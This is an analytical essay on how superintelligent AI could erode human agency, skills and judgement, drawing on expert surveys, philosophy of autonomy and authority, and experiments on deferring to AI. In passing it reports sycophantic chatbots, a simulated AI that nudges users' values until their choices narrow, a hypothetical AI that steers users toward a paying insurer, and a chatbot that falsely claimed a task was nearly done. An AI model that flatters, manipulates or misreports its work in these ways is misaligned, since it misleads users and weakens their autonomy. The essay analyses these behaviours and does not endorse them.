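# How living alongside superintelligent AI could change people and societies: agency, skills, dependence and inequality

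## What superintelligence is, and how its effects on people can be studied now

A superintelligence is an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, law, medicine and running a company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the writing since has dealt with whether people could keep such a system under control. A separate question is how living alongside it would change people, even if it does what they ask. They may stop practising skills that the AI has mastered, leave more of their decisions to it, or need one another less. People with good access to it may also gain a growing advantage over those without.

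A chess engine beats every grandmaster, but it is not a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. A grandmaster who loses to an engine can still teach, write or change profession, whereas a superintelligence would leave hardly any neighbouring field to move to. Its work would also be harder to check. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, but few could tell whether advice about a marriage or a pension reform was the best available, and the most competent judge would be the AI itself.

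The AI of December 2026 does not meet the definition. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. AI is already widely used. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. Many people presumably use both,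 so the two figures cannot be added together.

### Three sources of evidence

Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so every claim about its effects is an inference from other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from the AI people use today. The most direct comes from experiments that give an assistant to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare what each group learns or remembers. These experiments are an imperfect guide because the systems tested make mistakes that a superintelligence would not, and because participants return after an hour or a semester to a world where teachers and employers still expect them to think for themselves. Today's users may also be behaving like beginners. In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention, argues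 that people often adopt a technology unthinkingly in its first years and grow more deliberate later. If she is right, present-day studies overstate some of the lasting effects.

Unlike those experiments, fields in which AI already surpasses people let researchers study how people respond to real superiority over years. Chess and Go players have long lived with better machines, and mathematicians are beginning to. Games are unusual, though, because their rules settle what counts as winning and people play them by choice. Saund (2025), a research scientist writing for Elon University on the future of human traits, expects human competence to atrophy as people depend on AI, while some keep up everyday thinking as a hobby, much as chess players do now. But clubs, ratings and tournaments keep chess players practising, and the lack of anything similar for reading a contract or weighing two job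 offers weakens the comparison.

Formal models and thought experiments are the remaining source of evidence. A modeller derives the consequences of stated assumptions, for instance about how much effort people put into learning when an AI will answer for them. A thought experiment does the same in words. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who imagines people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, while people become less able to think critically and the companies gain influence. Such reasoning can cover systems that can't be measured because they don't exist yet. It shows what would happen under the stated conditions, but not whether those conditions hold. A conclusion deserves more confidence when an experiment, the history of a field where AI has surpassed people, and a model all support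 it, because each has a different weakness.

### Does the harm depend on the AI making mistakes?

Some findings of harm from today's AI will probably also apply to a far better AI, while others probably won't. A simple way to sort them is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the AI had been right.

Some lawyers have filed court briefs citing cases that an AI invented. An expert whom Saeri and colleagues quote thinks a single such incident could easily cost $10,000. The harm happens when a lawyer asks for precedents, the AI makes one up, the lawyer fails to check it, and someone in court looks for the case and cannot find it. If the AI cites a real and relevant case instead, the same careless lawyer files a sound brief, so this kind of harm should shrink as systems improve.

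The harm from AI errors need not shrink steadily as systems improve. Another expert in the same study observed that because these systems are nearly accurate, people lose their suspicion over time and end up trusting them with everything. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong answers that the user catches. The share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught is then *e*(1 − *c*). As an invented example, suppose 5% of answers are wrong and the user catches 90% of the errors, so 0.5% of answers do damage. If a better system gets only 1% wrong, but its user has relaxed and catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% of answers do damage and the better system does more harm. The uncaught share can never exceed *e*, so it must eventually fall towards zero as *e* does. But each remaining error may do more harm if people trust a nearly faultless system with larger decisions.

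Lack of practice is different, because making a device more accurate does not reduce the loss of skill and can make it slightly worse. In one of the Elon essays, Rosalie Day, co-founder of a company that serves clinical research, remarks that smartphones have made map-reading skills obsolete. Suppose a driver has followed spoken directions for ten years, all of them correct, and has never planned a route. If the phone dies in a strange town, the driver will lack the map-reading skills that most drivers had in 1995. A device that occasionally gave wrong directions would at least have made the driver look at a map. The loss is a harm only if someone needs or values the skill, and many people will not miss map-reading. It is harder to dismiss when the unpractised skill is judging whether advice is any good.

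A few harms fit neither example, because they come from what developers build an AI to do. Jackson cites research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found some popular chatbots in 2025 were 50% more sycophantic than humans. People who consulted flattering models about a quarrel became less willing to repair the relationship and more certain that they were right, and they trusted those models more than neutral ones. A more capable system could flatter more convincingly, so "mistake" in this test has to mean a failure of ability. When an AI serves aims that conflict with its user's interests, the remedy is to change those aims, because greater ability doesn't protect the user.

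### Three psychological needs

Whether losing a skill or handing over a decision harms someone depends partly on what people need to live well. The best-known psychological account of these needs is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan of the University of Rochester developed from the 1970s on. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly, for reasons one endorses. Competence is the sense of being effective at what one does and getting better at it. Relatedness is the sense of being close to others, caring for them and mattering to them.

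In this theory, people can act autonomously while relying on others. A patient who understands a doctor's advice and gladly follows it is acting autonomously, whereas a teenager who rebels because friends expect it may not be. The theory also deals with what people feel, which questionnaires can record, but autonomy in the fuller sense requires that a person's aims and judgements really are their own. A skilfully manipulated person could therefore score high on the questionnaire and still lack autonomy in this sense.

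Experiments support part of the theory. In a typical one, people work on an interesting puzzle, and some are promised payment. The experimenter then leaves them alone and times how long they continue. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 such experiments in 1999 and found that promised payments reduced later interest, while praise for good work raised it. They argue that payment feels like control and praise strengthens people's sense of competence. Judy Cameron and colleagues reviewed much the same literature in 2001 and found that rewards reduced interest in a narrower range of circumstances.

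The claim that the needs are universal rests mostly on surveys. For a 2015 paper, Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues questioned 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people who felt more autonomous, competent and connected reported greater well-being, even if they expressed little desire for these things. This suggests that people could hand over to AI something they need without noticing that they want it. Surveys of this kind show that the feelings go together, but they cannot establish which causes which, because cheerful people may rate their freedom and friendships more generously.

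No study has tested the theory on people who live among machines that do nearly everything better, and the theory does not settle how they would fare. The need for competence is a need to feel effective, not to be the best. Amateur runners get satisfaction from a faster time even though cars are faster. It is less clear that people would feel effective doing work that an AI could do in a second and nobody needs a person to do.

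### How experts rate the danger

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert also chose up to three risks as their main concerns.

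One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control. They may end up disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or mentally weakened. The description applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. This risk ranked outside the top five both for severity and for how many experts chose it as a concern. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%). A related risk, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

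The low ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the severity scale had no separate area for lost skill or lost purpose. It covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and an expert worried about those losses had to rate them under one of the listed areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security threats are easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for a process that works through habit. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because others would neglect it during the years when it could still be steered. Another gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with practical countermeasures, and cited gradual disempowerment, the loss of collective human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The panel as a whole put the chance of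 catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, even with countermeasures.

These figures are the opinions of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than proven forecasters do.

Elon University's canvass of experts, published in Anderson and Rainie (2026), *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, has a narrower focus and a more worried tone. *New Report* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), the university's press release, says that 386 experts answered at least one question between December 2025 and February 2026, and that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in key functions of society within ten years. Janna Anderson sums up the fear in the essays as a "cumulative reallocation of human agency" that continues until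 people find it hard to contest or even notice what has changed. The sample was not random, and only 251 respondents answered the essay question. That question stated that AI was likely to play a much more significant role before asking about new vulnerabilities, so its wording encouraged some of the worry in the answers. Respondents also weren't asked to rank agency against risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, which may explain much of the contrast with the Delphi panel.

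Some of the essays are hopeful. Doc Searls, an internet pioneer, expects people to own and run personal AI that they control instead of a company, as they came to own personal computers. The futurist Jamais Cascio thinks today's AI weakens people's ability to cope with trouble, but he sees no reason why machine minds could not strengthen it, and his best hope is that someone builds better AI. He complains partly about invented facts and flattery, which better AI could fix. But he also says people need backup abilities for when systems fail. People have little occasion to practice those abilities when a system hardly ever fails.

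An earlier Elon canvass asked more than 300 experts how twelve human traits would change by 2035. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reports that they expected mostly negative change in nine, including the sense of agency and the willingness to think deeply. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's account of the same canvass lists decision-making and problem-solving among the three traits for which more experts expected improvement than decline. The two forecasts are compatible, since a person who takes good advice from an AI can make better decisions and feel less in charge of them.

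## What human agency is and the different ways of losing it

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act effectively on them. People who warn that AI will take it away have different losses in mind. Some mean that people will no longer be able to do things for themselves, and others that people will stop feeling in control. Others may worry that people's aims will not be their own, that their choices will make no difference, or that someone else could overrule them at will. AI could cause any one of these losses without the rest.

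Daniel, an invented example, is a retired nurse with early prostate cancer. He can choose surgery, radiotherapy, or regular tests with no treatment for now, and the best choice depends partly on how he weighs a small risk from the cancer against possible incontinence and impotence from treatment. An AI that knows more about the disease than any doctor helps him decide. If all goes well, he can judge the options himself, feels that the decision is his, follows his own priorities, and gets the care he chooses, and nobody has the power to interfere.

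### Ability and the feeling of control

Suppose Daniel could once read a scan report and compare survival figures on his own, but after ten years of asking an AI, he can no longer do either. He has lost an ability, but with the AI's explanations he can still choose by his own priorities, feel in charge and get what he asks for. The loss may not trouble him until the AI is unavailable or he has reason to doubt it.

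Suppose instead that he has kept his skills, but the AI's advice is so quick and fluent that he leaves the conversation feeling that the decision happened to him. He did make the decision, and the treatment would have been different if he had answered differently. He has lost only the feeling of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency.

This feeling is a fallible guide to real control, according to a review of the neuroscience in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023). One leading theory is that the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. When the two match, the person feels responsible for the result. This comparison helps people tell whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it, but not where the wish to move it came from.

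### Aims that are one's own

Suppose the AI learned about prostate surgery mostly from online posts, which unhappy patients write more often than satisfied ones. Over several weeks, its examples make Daniel dread incontinence far more than before, and he decides against surgery. He understands the options, feels in control and gets what he asks for. Nobody planned the change or could have steered it. Even so, it is doubtful whether the priority behind his choice is his own. If it isn't, he has lost the part of agency called autonomy.

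The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity. In the best-known account of authenticity, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, people act on their own desires when they also want those desires to move them. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving had no power over him fails this test. Daniel passes it, because he thinks his new fear is sensible and is glad to act on it.

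Critics object that whatever distorted a desire may also have distorted the person's approval of it. Requiring people to approve of their approval would raise the same doubt, as would every further level. John Christman therefore looks at how the desire developed. His first condition, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020), is that the person did not resist the desire's development when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Daniel would probably have resisted if he had known that a lopsided set of stories was feeding his fear. He would have had little reason to object if a nurse had introduced him to ten typical patients, even if he had ended up just as afraid.

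Christman's test becomes harder to apply as the AI becomes more capable. A very persuasive system could also get Daniel to approve of how it had changed him. Philosophers who defend the historical approach add that the person's reflection must be free of distorting influences. But someone then has to tell a distortion from a good explanation, and perhaps no human can do that when the explanation comes from a superintelligence.

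### Influence on what happens

Daniel could also lose influence by accident. Suppose a software fault deletes his answer, and the hospital gives him its default treatment, which happens to be the one he chose. He had the skill to decide, he felt in control, his priorities were his own and nobody had power over him. But he would have received the same treatment whatever he had said.

Influence is harder to trace when a group decides. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose looking at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. For example, if a panel of five doctors chooses treatments by majority vote, any three of them can decide. If the hospital adds four AI systems with a vote each, a majority becomes five. The doctors can then prevail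 without an AI only if all of them agree, while the four AIs need just one doctor.

Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. Human influence also shrinks if the hospital removes doctors from the panel, or if the doctors keep all the votes but an AI selects which treatments they may consider. The RAND researchers suggest tracking such changes by measuring the size and membership of the smallest decisive coalitions. At the extreme, a single coalition decides everything. The method suits bodies with clear voting rules, but it would reveal less about a panel whose doctors hold every vote and always follow the AI's recommendation.

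### Security against another's power

In the last version of the story, Daniel understands his options, feels in control, follows his own priorities and gets the treatment he wants. But the company that runs the AI can change his treatment order at any time, and he has no right of appeal. The company has never done so and has no plans to.

Philosophers disagree about whether Daniel is free. Thomas Hobbes thought people are unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want, and nothing prevents Daniel. Isaiah Berlin objected that on this view a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought a free person must have every option open, including the ones they don't want, but Daniel meets that condition too.

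Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, thinks people are not free if someone else can take away their options at will, even if those options are open now. His classic example is the slave of a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, and he defines freedom as its absence. The power to penalize an option or mislead the person about it is enough for domination, even without the power to block the option. Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Daniel may fail this test, because he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

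The remedy in Daniel's case is fairly clear. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's ideas to AI, describes freedom as "antipower", a power that people hold over those who govern their lives. A right of appeal, a rival provider or a law against tampering would give Daniel some of this power.

Such protections may not work against a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such an AI would dominate people even if it had a limited role in government, sincerely tried to fulfil its mandate, and could legally be overruled by human institutions. Central banks also know more than the politicians who oversee them, but legislators understand enough to judge the results and can change a bank's mandate. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if nobody could tell when to use it or enforce the decision. Reforming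 the institution, the usual remedy for domination, would not narrow the gap in ability between people and the AI.

If the argument is right, this loss grows as AI improves, even if the AI makes no mistakes. But the argument assumes that the AI is an agent with a will of its own. If it is not, the people who can retrain it are the ones who dominate. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how congenial the powerful party finds interfering. An AI with a strong and stable disposition against interfering would then dominate people less than an indifferent one, although Pettit's example of the kindly master shows that he would not accept good character as a complete safeguard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* itself allows that several superintelligences with different objectives might check one another.

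### How an obedient AI could still deplete agency

Mitelut and colleagues argue that people could lose their agency even to an AI that does exactly what they want. They criticize "intent alignment", the common idea that an AI is safe if it acts as people intend.

1. People's intentions have outside causes, such as upbringing, culture and politics, and AI is becoming another.
2. People cannot reliably notice when something has changed their intentions, because nearly all their aims feel like their own.
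3. An intent-aligned AI chooses the action that it expects people to judge best.
4. It can earn a good judgement by meeting people's existing aims, or by leading them towards aims that are easier to meet.
5. When problems are hard, changing the aims is the simpler solution, so a powerful optimiser will find it unless its developers penalise it.

They conclude that such an AI will gradually narrow what people want and can do, even without lying, seeking power or misunderstanding anyone. They think this necessarily results from the optimisation.

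Few would dispute that intentions have outside causes. The evidence that people can't detect changes in their aims is weaker, because much of it comes from studies of simple movements over a few seconds, while the argument is about values that shift over years. The claim that changing people will be easier for optimisers is the most doubtful, because it depends on what developers reward. An AI rewarded separately for each answer gains nothing by changing what a user will want next month, but an AI rewarded for the user's satisfaction over a year does. The danger therefore seems real for some training methods but not inevitable for all.

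Mitelut and colleagues support the argument with simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that give equal rewards in the long run. The value the person places on each action drifts at random, and the person keeps choosing all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action the person seems to value most and slightly raises the value the person places on it. This nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing a single action almost all the time.

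A rough calculation shows how such a weak nudge can matter. If each random push moves a value one unit up or down, most pushes cancel out, and after 10,000 steps the value is typically about 100 units from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 units per step that always goes the same way adds 50 units over the same period. Letting the AI know only the person's original values slowed the narrowing but did not stop it. Only a fixed limit on how far values could move preserved the choices.

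The researchers built the nudge into the model, so the simulation shows what happens if recommendations make an option more attractive, but not that an AI would discover this strategy for itself. The result is still troubling because the simulated person collects more reward with the AI than without it, so a company that measured only satisfaction would count the narrowing as a success.

When Mitelut posted a summary, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that people typically value agency, so an AI that had learned their values properly would protect it. Mitelut replied that an AI that treats agency as one value among many will trade it away for others, and that human values are flexible enough to let this happen. This reply is more convincing for an AI that follows whatever people want at the moment than for one that gives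 weight to how people would feel about having their wants changed.

### A formula for preserving agency

Mitelut and colleagues want developers to give AI a separate objective of preserving agency. In their definition, a person has goals 1 to *k*, all of which promote well-being. Let *f*₁ be the value of goal 1 now, taking into account how achievable it is, and *f*₁′ its value after the AI acts. The action's agency score is

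*u*₁*f*₁′ + *u*₂*f*₂′ + … + *u*ₖ*f*ₖ′

where each multiplier *u* is 1 if the goal has kept or increased its value, and a penalty factor ζ (zeta) if its value has fallen. The AI picks the action with the highest sum of this score and expected human approval. A fuller version adds up the scores of everyone the action affects.

The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another, but it can't do this as written. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, for a score of 20. An action raises one to 25 and destroys the other. The destroyed goal contributes ζ × 0, which is zero whatever ζ is, so the score rises to 25. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would fix this. If the penalty were two points for every point lost, the action would score 25 − 20 = 5, and the AI would reject it.

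The repaired score can count education as depleting agency. Suppose that a career in football is worth 10 to a twelve-year-old girl and a career in medicine only 2, because it is out of her reach. Six years of good schooling raise medicine to 12, but leave less time for training and lower football to 6. Her total rises from 12 to 18, but the penalty for the four points lost on football is 8, so her repaired score falls from 12 to 10. With a milder penalty, school would no longer count as depleting her agency, but neither would an AI that narrowed people's lives in exchange for similar gains.

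The formula handles good advice better. If the AI persuades Daniel to give up a worthless herbal cure, he loses no agency under the formula, because it includes only goals that promote well-being. But someone has to decide which goals those are. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to make more of these evaluations over time, because they argue that people can't foresee the effects of a superintelligence's actions. People would then depend on the AI's judgement about what is good for them.

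The formula also has a problem whichever valuation of goals it uses. If *f* measures what a goal is really worth, an AI could completely change what Daniel cares about without affecting the score, as long as his options stayed open. The score would then not reflect the harm the argument is about. If *f* measures what Daniel thinks a goal is worth, honest advice that puts him off surgery counts as a loss. A better way to separate education from manipulation is to look at how the change happened, as Christman does. A good teacher gives reasons that pupils can examine and later reject, and most former pupils would not object on learning how school changed them.

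Although Mitelut and colleagues cite Pettit, they use "non-domination" to mean having several valuable goals to choose from. A slave could score highly on this measure if a kind master left him free to choose among such goals. They admit that the full calculation may be intractable and suggest, as a practical substitute, checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This check would rule out enslavement and allow education, but it would be unlikely to detect a patient's gradually growing fear of surgery.

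### What daily users feel

People who use AI every day often feel that they are gaining agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. The study came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which also funded it. Participants recorded video diaries about their use of chatbots, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. The study looked at a broad sense of being capable, not the momentary feeling of having caused something.

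Participants described gains of five kinds:

- Instrumental: getting tasks done, such as repairing a door.
- Cognitive: thinking clearly and forming opinions.
- Affective: understanding and managing emotions.
- Relational: dealing with other people.
- Structural: finding one's way through institutions. A parent in Singapore, for instance, learned enough about autism to question a son's clinicians.

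Structural gains were less common than the other kinds. Many participants also felt powerless over what AI would do to jobs and society, even if they felt capable in their own lives.

Errors did little to put off the AI users Beacock and colleagues studied. A business owner, given the pseudonym Rhonda, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had been given a made-up investment figure by a chatbot said it could not break his trust because he had never trusted it. The researchers conclude that such users care less about whether the chatbot is reliable than about whether using it makes them feel more capable. However, they recruited only people who already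 used AI daily, so the study excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake.

People with unstable lives and little support gained the most. Angela, who had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and was estranged from friends and family, used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with many friends and interests, used AI mainly to save time at work and noticed only practical benefits. People who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it failed, while confident users switched to another tool.

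These feelings are not evidence of greater influence. A participant in Singapore attributed her higher pay to AI, but nobody knows what she would have earned without it. A chatbot's encouragement can also raise confidence without improving anything else. One musician said hers seemed "invested in my growth". Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. Finding out would take a randomised experiment that compared people's pay, health and success in disputes instead of their impressions.

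A superintelligence would give better advice, so more of the practical gains would probably be real. But a user could feel capable in all five ways and still be situationally disempowered, meaning that their beliefs are inaccurate, their values are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Feeling capable also would not protect users from the company behind the system. If the company raised its prices or changed the chatbot's character, Nathan would lose some convenience, but Angela would lose her main source of advice and companionship.

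## Letting AI decide: when deferring to a better judge is reasonable

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement in place of one's own, and it is often sensible. Airline passengers leave the flying to the pilot, and few patients recalculate the dose on a prescription. If a doctor's knowledge is a good reason to follow medical advice, people would have an even better reason to follow the advice of an AI that knew more than any doctor.

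### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose Daniel, the invented patient with early prostate cancer, faces 1,000 yes/no questions about his illness, such as whether a new pain is a side effect of a drug. On his own he would get 70% of them right, and the AI gets 95% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Daniel is as accurate as usual on the questions the AI gets wrong. Of the 300 questions Daniel gets wrong, the AI gets 95%, or 285, right. Of the 700 he gets right, the AI gets 5%, or 35, wrong. They therefore disagree 320 times, and the AI is right about 89% of those times.

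In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *p*, the AI's share of correct answers when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

An AI that is right 99.9% of the time would be right in over 99% of its disagreements with Daniel. In 10,000 questions, they would disagree about 3,004 times, and Daniel would be right in 7 of those cases.

When he and the 95% AI disagree, the AI is right about eight times as often as he is. So even if he feels sure that the AI is wrong, he should overrule it only on evidence that is more than eight times as likely to appear when he is right as when the AI is. For the 99.9% AI, the threshold is about 430 times. Few hunches are that reliable, because people also feel sure when they are mistaken.

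The argument does not depend much on the AI's errors being independent of Daniel's. In the worst case for the 95%-accurate AI, all 50 of its mistakes fall on questions that Daniel gets right, and it is still right in 300 of their 350 disagreements, or 86%. If all its mistakes fall on questions that he also gets wrong, it is right every time they disagree.

More importantly, these figures are averages over many kinds of question. Daniel may be right 99% of the time about how much pain he is in. If the AI is right 95% of the time about that, it will be right in only 16% of their disagreements. The arithmetic therefore supports deferring only on the kinds of question where the AI is better.

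### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

Daniel will get fewer questions right if he regularly chooses his own answer over that of a better AI, even if he does so because he wants to treat the AI's answer as one consideration among several. He will get 950 of the 1,000 questions right if he always defers to the 95% AI, but only 825 if he follows it in a random half of their disagreements and himself in the other half.

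The legal philosopher Joseph Raz develops this thought into a theory of authority in *The Problem of Authority*, which asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people who obey it. Following its guidance must make them better at acting on the reasons they already have. Daniel, for instance, already has reason to avoid dangerous drug combinations. If he avoids them more reliably by following the AI than by reading the leaflets, the AI meets this condition.

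Being obeyed doesn't make an authority legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey it, partly because many of them believe it has the right to rule. Similarly, millions of people could obey a chatbot even if its advice isn't good enough to justify doing so.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2012) applied Raz's principles to belief. She argues that people cannot test their senses and memory without using them, so they have to trust themselves to some extent. Consistency requires them to trust other people too, because other people have similar faculties, and some of those people are better placed to find the truth on a given subject. Zagzebski concludes that when a person conscientiously judges that an authority's beliefs will survive later reflection better than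 beliefs they would form alone, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons instead of being added to them. She counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so an AI could easily qualify.

In her review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, Anne Baril questions the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Zagzebski defends self-trust as a way to avoid inner conflict. Baril replies that a benefit of trusting oneself need not be a reason to trust others. If people trusted themselves only because someone would give them a cupcake for it, they would have no reason to trust a neighbour with similar faculties. The step is even weaker for an AI, which does not work like a human mind. But trust doesn't require similarity. People trust thermometers because the readings have proved correct, and an AI's record can justify deferring to it in the same way.

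*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) criticises the demand that people replace all their own reasons with the authority's judgment, especially when they already agree with it. If a student has proved a theorem and then learns that a famous mathematician believes it, it would be odd for her to stop counting the proof as a reason. A milder rule would let her keep her reasons and still follow the authority when she and the authority disagree. It would give the same answers in Daniel's case and leave him better able to notice if the AI's advice became strange.

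### Knowing whom to trust

Deferring is reasonable only if the AI is better, and Daniel has to judge that with the same mind that gets 30% of the medical questions wrong. He could check its record of past answers, as people do with weather forecasts, but confirming a very low error rate takes a lot of checking. An AI that made one mistake in 1,000 answers would still have about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake, so someone would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. Daniel can't do that himself, and if he relied on a testing organisation to do it, he would be deferring to the testers as well as to the AI.

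Results from testing an AI's judgment would apply only to questions like the ones tested. Doctors can check an AI's predictions about a tumour because they can eventually see whether it has grown. But the AI's record on tumours may reveal little about its advice on emigration, since nobody can rerun a person's life to see whether emigrating was a mistake.

The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that errors are accidental. Imagine an AI that answers 999 questions out of 1,000 honestly and on the other one recommends an insurer that pays its developer. Its answers would be 99.9% correct, but it would mislead Daniel on the question where its developer had a motive to mislead him. Zagzebski argues that people may presume others are sincere, because they themselves naturally tell the truth unless they have a special reason not to. That presumption does not carry over to an AI, because its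 answers depend on how a company trained it, and the company may have such a reason however capable the AI is.

### Questions of value

The arithmetic also only works if there is a right answer, and Daniel's choice of treatment may not have one. But part of his choice depends on a forecast, such as how unhappy incontinence would make him after two years. An AI with the records of thousands of similar patients might predict that better than he could. The argument for deferring therefore applies to value questions more than it first seems to.

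The remaining question is how much unhappiness Daniel should accept for a better chance of a longer life. If the answer depends only on what he cares about, the AI can be "95% right" only about what he would decide after careful thought. That prediction could help him, as a remark from an old friend might, but he can still consider it and find that it does not fit him.

Zagzebski extends her argument to moral questions, which many philosophers think have right answers, unlike matters of personal taste. Baril resists this because she thinks an important part of living well is understanding the reasons for one's moral beliefs and holding the beliefs for those reasons. Suppose a man gives up meat only because an AI told him to. He can't explain the decision to his children or work out whether it covers oysters. He could ask the AI about oysters too and get the right answer, but he would still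 be following instructions instead of acting out of concern for animals, so more accurate advice doesn't answer Baril's objection.

### The worth of deciding for oneself

Raz's theory has a second requirement, the independence condition, which can rule out deferring even to a better judge. *The Service Conception* limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Drug doses easily meet this condition. Choosing whom to marry probably doesn't, even if an AI could pick a more compatible partner, because part of what people value in a marriage is that each chose the other.

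If Daniel decides everything himself, he makes 25 more mistakes per 100 questions than the 95% AI would, and about 30 more than the 99.9% AI would. On such questions, then, most of the gap opens well before AI becomes superintelligent. On harder questions, where the 95% AI might do little better than Daniel, the gap would grow more steeply as AI improved. Someone who values deciding for themselves can reasonably accept the extra mistakes when choosing a holiday and defer to the AI when choosing a chemotherapy drug.

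Daniel could get the facts from the AI and weigh them himself. This is probably the best arrangement for many personal decisions, but it protects him less than it seems to, because a one-sided selection of true facts could still change his priorities.

### How carefully people check AI answers

The case for deferring to AI assumes people have some reason to think it is the better judge. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when that reason is weak. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in contrast to cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of the work but keep thinking about the problem.

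Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer a random selection of the puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a confident explanation.

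People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access scored 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

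In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in a group without payment or feedback. But their accuracy was still only 45.5% when the advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot. In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow it.

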